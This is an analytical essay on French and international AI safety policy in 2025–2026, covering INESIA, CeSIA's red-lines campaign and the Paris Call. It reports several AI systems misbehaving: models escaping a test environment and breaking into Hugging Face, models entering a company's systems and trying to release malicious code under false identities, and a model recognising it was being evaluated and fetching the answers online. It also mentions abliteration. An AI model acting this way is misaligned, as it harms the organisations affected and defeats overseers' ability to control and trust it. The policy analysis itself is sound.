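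ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four areas of work. In cybersecurity, INESIA measures how far AI models can contribute to a cyberattack. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, it measures how much sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry models provide. Its work on information manipulation examines where models stand on competing narratives in public debate, which should help the state detect foreign influence campaigns. The fourth area is AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. ANSSI's description of this area repeats the cybersecurity description word for word, probably by mistake, so it is unclear what INESIA measures there.

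On the same day, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on evaluating AI in cybersecurity. Their starting point was that advanced models can analyse source code, reason about mathematical problems and carry out complex technical tasks. In its summary, ANSSI stressed that these abilities could help defenders find vulnerabilities quickly, but did not give the models' scores or say whether attackers or defenders stood to gain more.

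The report still marks a change since 2024, when the AI Commission dismissed cyber risk in two sentences. By the end of 2026, three public bodies thought the subject needed experiments. The state no longer assumes the commission was right, though the experiments may yet show that it was.

On 14 October 2026, President Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, took this as a sign that AI now ranked with nuclear weapons and space. Loupia also pointed out that new cybersecurity duties for companies still depended on a law that the Assemblée nationale had not debated in full session, almost two years after the European deadline.

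### National security and loss of control

ANSSI stated that all four areas are meant to adapt the state's response to the risks AI poses to national security. In three of them, a familiar adversary (a hacker, a terrorist or a foreign propagandist) uses a model to do harm, and INESIA wants to know how much the model helps. A biological attack could do enormous damage, but in all three areas a person is still directing the AI.

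Some of the results would still be useful to people who worry about existential risk. A model that could break into well-protected computers could more easily escape its developers' control, so a low score on INESIA's cyber tests would be mildly reassuring. A high score would be harder to interpret, because these tests measure what a model can do for an attacker. To judge the risk of losing control, testers also need to know how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm, for example whether it hides its actions, behaves better when it detects a test, or resists being switched off.

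ANSSI does not mention any such test in its descriptions. The work on agents is the most likely to include one, since an agent can act for some time without human approval. But the only use ANSSI gave for results about agents is in recommendations on computer security, including how to deploy agents safely. An organisation can follow such advice without asking whether an agent has aims of its own.

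INESIA's general mission is broader. It includes studying the behaviour of advanced AI and limiting "large-scale" risks, which would certainly include loss of control. Its plans for 2027 include diagnosing incidents and developing French expertise in adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Both could uncover the behaviour that CeSIA and Pause IA fear. However, ANSSI called the planned expertise "sovereign", which recalls the AI Commission's worry about dependence on foreign powers.

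INESIA is therefore good evidence that the French state takes the misuse of frontier models seriously, but only weak evidence that it has changed its position on existential risk. Its designers could have fully agreed with the AI Commission's answer on extinction and still built the same institute. If the government considered loss of control a leading danger, it would probably have named it among the institute's areas of work.

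INESIA does not belong to an AI company, but SGDSN answers to the Prime Minister, and DGE's job is to help French businesses grow. If INESIA found that the next Mistral model was dangerous, the finding would reach officials who also want Mistral to succeed, which is the conflict of interest that Rignell described in 2024. In November 2026 the Élysée published the Paris Call, which includes a demand for independent assessment of AI, but INESIA still has no legal guarantee that it can publish a result the government dislikes.

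## From a call for red lines to the Paris Call of November 2026

INESIA can measure a model's abilities, but no government has told it which abilities or behaviours would be unacceptable. When the institute presented its first results, CeSIA had already spent more than a year asking governments to agree on red lines, meaning AI uses or behaviours that an international agreement would forbid outright.

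### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Segerie and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, launched their campaign at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. CeSIA and The Future Society's *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* (2025), known in English as the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urges governments to reach a political agreement by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. It warns that AI may soon far surpass human abilities, that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively, and that meaningful human control will become harder to keep. It also lists engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and human rights violations as dangers. It does not mention extinction, so people who doubt that AI could end humanity can still sign it.

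More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations signed the call for red lines. They include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award, among them Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The scholar Kate Crawford, who is better known for criticising AI's present harms, also signed. The French signatories include the climatologist Jean Jouzel, the former environment minister Brice Lalonde and the AI researcher Laurence Devillers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed too. So did PauseAI, although it wants much more than a set of prohibitions.

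The organisers give examples of possible red lines but endorse none of them. Some concern uses of AI: giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons, letting weapons kill without meaningful human control, or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern the systems themselves, and states could forbid AI that copies or significantly improves itself without explicit human authorisation, or AI that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. The organisers call this last rule the termination principle.

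Leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats made it easier to collect signatures but postponed the hardest disagreements. For example, developers already use AI to write code for later models, and negotiators would have to decide when this counts as a system significantly improving itself.

Governments have not met the deadline in any substantial way. The organisers described two acceptable outcomes for the end of 2026: a General Assembly resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations, or a joint statement by willing states opening treaty negotiations. Neither is known to have happened by early December. The organisers had also hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration adopted there was very cautious, and CeSIA counted 15 uses of the word "voluntary" in it. CeSIA blamed this partly on the Trump administration,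 which said it totally rejected global governance of AI.

Fifteen months was a short time for such an agreement. The organisers cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as proof that rivals can cooperate, and the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 as proof that smaller powers can act without the largest ones. The landmine precedent is attractive for France but does not transfer well to AI, because a country that gives up landmines removes a danger from its own territory whatever others do, while a model trained in California or Beijing could harm people in every country that had signed an AI agreement.

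### CeSIA's criticism of French policy

CeSIA took part in the Paris summit of February 2025 and later criticised the policy announced there. Segerie's CV (2026) lists a safety symposium that CeSIA co-organised, with Bengio and Stuart Russell as speakers, and an official side event with partners including the UN. Segerie has also spoken twice at the French Senate, once before the AI minister. Segerie described a widening gap between what AI can do and people's means of controlling it in an ai-phi seminar talk, *Are We Losing Control?*

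CeSIA mainly complains that France promoted AI without obtaining any rules for it. In *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* (only 8% of the French want to accelerate AI), published in May 2026, CeSIA recalled Macron's promise at the summit to accelerate and said no significant progress on international coordination had followed. It also criticised France for supporting the Digital Omnibus, a European bill that would delay the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by nearly two years. In an earlier newsletter, *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* (who benefits from simplifying the rules?), CeSIA objected that the European Commission's plans would let AI providers judge their own case.

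CeSIA makes the same objection in its comments on military AI. In February 2025, France sponsored a declaration that no machine should make a life-or-death decision without human control, and 27 states signed it. CeSIA's *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions* (2026, "Hell is paved with good inventions") credited France for this but noted that the text is not binding. CeSIA has instead proposed an international body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would inspect AI developers and check that they respected common red lines.

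CeSIA also argues that the public supports its position. It commissioned an OpinionWay poll in which 8% of French respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, and 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily. Nearly eight in ten wanted countries to agree on bans covering any AI use or ability that endangers people's lives or basic rights, and 75% were worried about losing control of certain AI systems.

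These results are some evidence that Macron's policy was unpopular, but CeSIA chose the subject of the poll and had a stake in the answers. Asking people whether a danger worries them does not show how likely they think it is or what they would give up to avoid it. Losing control of "certain" systems could mean something much less serious than human extinction.

### The comparison with aircraft

In July 2026, CeSIA made a more detailed case for regulation in *Attachez vos ceintures* (fasten your seatbelts). The paper began with CS-25, the 1,389-page European safety standard for aeroplanes heavier than 5,700 kg. Manufacturers must show that each failure that could destroy the aircraft has a less than one in a billion chance of occurring per hour of flight. An aeroplane that never landed would suffer any particular one of these failures less than once in 114,000 years on average. The limit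 applies to each failure separately, so an aeroplane with 100 possible failures, all just within the limit, would have a total risk of about one in ten million per hour.

Aircraft manufacturers must also plan for deliberate attacks, for instance by fitting cockpit doors that resist gunfire. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency checks their evidence, and its own pilots take part in the test flights. But under the AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models set their own thresholds for acceptable risk and evaluate themselves against them. CeSIA pointed out that nobody may sell pressure cookers or cement in Europe under such rules.

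If governments regulated AI like aircraft, a developer would have to prove before release that its model met a limit set by a public authority. The proof would have to cover attacks as well as accidents, and outside examiners would test the model themselves. At present, others are largely responsible for discovering that a model is dangerous.

The number itself does not carry over to AI. Aircraft engineers can reach one in a billion because they know how parts fail and can add backups. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. Copies of an AI model are not independent, because they share the same flaws and may all fail in the same situation. An AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which an aircraft part does not. CeSIA had reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, worked out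 that it was being evaluated and retrieved the answers online.

It is also unclear what unit would replace the hour of flight. A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion requests would allow about one a day from a model that answers a billion requests a day.

The comparison with aviation also has the same historical problem as the AI Commission's comparison with railways. Aviation authorities wrote many of their rules after crashes, when other people were still alive to investigate. CeSIA also asserted that aviation had developed because of its safety standards, and that the lack of outside evaluation explained the daily incidents involving AI. It gave no evidence for either claim beyond the comparison itself.

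An outside examiner would be useful even if nobody could calculate the overall risk, because inspectors can find faults that a developer has missed or would prefer to ignore. The gap that CeSIA described is narrower than it sounds, because from 2 August 2026 the European Commission could use its powers over general-purpose models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers still do not need an independent certificate before release. On 9 July, CeSIA, six other European organisations and researchers including Bengio and Russell had written to the Commission's president to ask that the Commission use its new powers. The seminar's organisers describe CeSIA as an official evaluator for the AI Act, so it may have an interest in compulsory evaluation, which would create more of that work.

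### The government changes its tone

That summer, AI models caused two sets of incidents that French ministers took seriously. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing models. Separately, versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, described both in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) and concluded that models that act outside their designers' limits are a very real threat.

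France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September, and Barrot used it to call a meeting about AI on the 23rd. Sam Altman of OpenAI attended in person, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined by video. Barrot described the meeting as the first step in an international effort to regulate AI that would take time but was irreversible.

This language is far from the AI Commission's in 2024, and Barrot called AI a threat before any system surpassed people at every task. But he was describing a threat to international security, which is a much weaker claim than a threat to human survival.

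French diplomacy was not entirely consistent. On 21 September, two days before the meeting, the Finnish president's office published a statement that AI must remain under human direction and control. Leaders of more than 20 countries, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, joined it. They asked for pre-deployment safety tests and independent evaluations, and proposed studying an international oversight mechanism. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France was not on the initial list, but noted that a missing signature does not amount to opposition. The French government gave no public explanation at the time.

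Macron held a defence council on AI on 14 October, then a larger meeting at the Élysée on 9 November. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, about 50 people took part in Paris or by video, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of AI companies. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined. Macron wrote afterwards that AI brought real risks to collective security, whereas at the 2025 summit he had mostly talked about catching up.

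It is hard to say how far the safety campaigners caused this change. CeSIA had helped to organise a discussion at Sciences Po to prepare for France's G7 presidency, and in February 2026, months before the break-in, the presidency had announced that it would seek an international consensus on AI safety. The government's interest was therefore not purely a reaction to the summer's incidents, but Barrot cited them when he explained why France had gone to the Security Council.

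### What the signatories promised

The participants' joint text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), opens with the economic promise of AI and the need for "safe adoption". The participants then commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework should cover misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

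Those last words bear on the question of official scepticism. In November 2026, France signed a text that treats loss of control, which the AI Commission had left out, as a risk to be managed alongside terrorism and hacking. The signatories do not say how likely loss of control is or mention extinction.

The full version, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains more specific promises:

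- Developers will disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and will install fail-safe mechanisms to shut down operations within their control, including during training and internal use.
- Governments will provide confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.
- Participants will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and build a public repository of testing methods.
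- Companies and governments will share information and develop early warning systems for serious incidents, including those in which people lose control of an AI.

Developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's trained refusals. Open models are particularly vulnerable because anyone can download and alter them. Mistral and Hugging Face both publish open models and signed this passage, which is more cautious about such models than the AI Commission was.

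The list of signatories grew after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch version adds the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, as well as Japan and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia appear on both lists, while the Japanese company Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian one. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Google, Meta, the United States and China were not among the signatories.

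Canada also lists four supporters from civil society, including Bengio's organisation LawZero and the French group SaferAI. CeSIA is not among them.

### The Paris Call beside the red lines

The signatories of the Paris Call did not agree to forbid anything. The promise of shutdown mechanisms comes closest, since it resembles the termination principle, but it is weaker. That principle would bar anyone from developing a system that people might be unable to switch off, whereas the companies in Paris promised only to be able to stop operations "within their control". Their promise would not cover a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers or that strangers had downloaded, although a shutdown would be most urgent in those cases.

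The Paris signatories also set no deadline for the common framework, the repository or the warning systems, although they wrote of the urgency of "tangible and immediate results". This makes it difficult to say when they would have broken their commitments.

The two texts are closer on verification. The red-lines campaign wants an impartial international body, modelled on the IAEA, to check compliance. The Paris signatories accept the principle of "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", which CeSIA had wanted. The Élysée's version also lists verification among the urgent priorities, but the word is missing from Canada's copy. The commitment for developers, however, is to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing practices, which leaves a company room to refuse. INESIA might carry out some of these assessments,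 but it would need the company's consent.

The campaigners and the Paris signatories differ most on enforcement. The campaigners envisage a binding treaty that governments would turn into national law, with licences for advanced systems and severe penalties. In Paris, the signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This promise could have some effect where an authority has strict standards, as the EU does to some extent, but there is nothing to comply with where an authority has no standards. The signatories also agreed no penalty for a company that breaks its promises.

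According to Stanciuc, CeSIA responded that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc also noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. The comparison largely supports this criticism, as does recent experience. Anthropic had abandoned a promise never to train or release a new model without sufficient safety measures, which CeSIA attributed to competitive pressure. Barrot made a similar point about the summer's incidents, which happened even though OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to make their models more secure.

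One can still reasonably argue for starting with voluntary commitments. The US government rejects global rules, so no treaty available in 2026 would have bound the American companies that build many of the most capable models. France could get OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to sign without waiting for their government. Employees, journalists and courts can also hold a company to its public promises, and regulators can later make those promises compulsory. Evaluation methods are still immature, so a treaty written now might make the wrong tests legally binding.

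This case is strongest if the commitments produce results. The British government wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), and Switzerland, which will host the next AI summit, has said it wants to return to questions of governance. If neither effort produces anything binding, CeSIA's objection will look much stronger.

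### The November march and the sceptics' doubts

Pause IA considered even an enforceable version of the Paris Call inadequate, because companies could keep building more powerful models as long as they tested them and could shut them down. It joined another group, Stop The AI Race, in calling a march in Paris for 14 November, five days after the Élysée meeting. The planned route began at the American embassy and passed the Chinese one. An international halt would achieve little without those two governments, and neither had signed Macron's text. No reliable turnout figure is known.

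The events of 2026 also bear on Rémi Noyon's doubts about the sceptics' case. The sceptics' claim that dangers would give some warning held up well. The break-in at Hugging Face was visible and did limited damage, and the Security Council was discussing it within about ten weeks. But such warnings are reassuring only if governments learn of them in time, and Barrot wrote that it would be naive to think they had heard about every incident.
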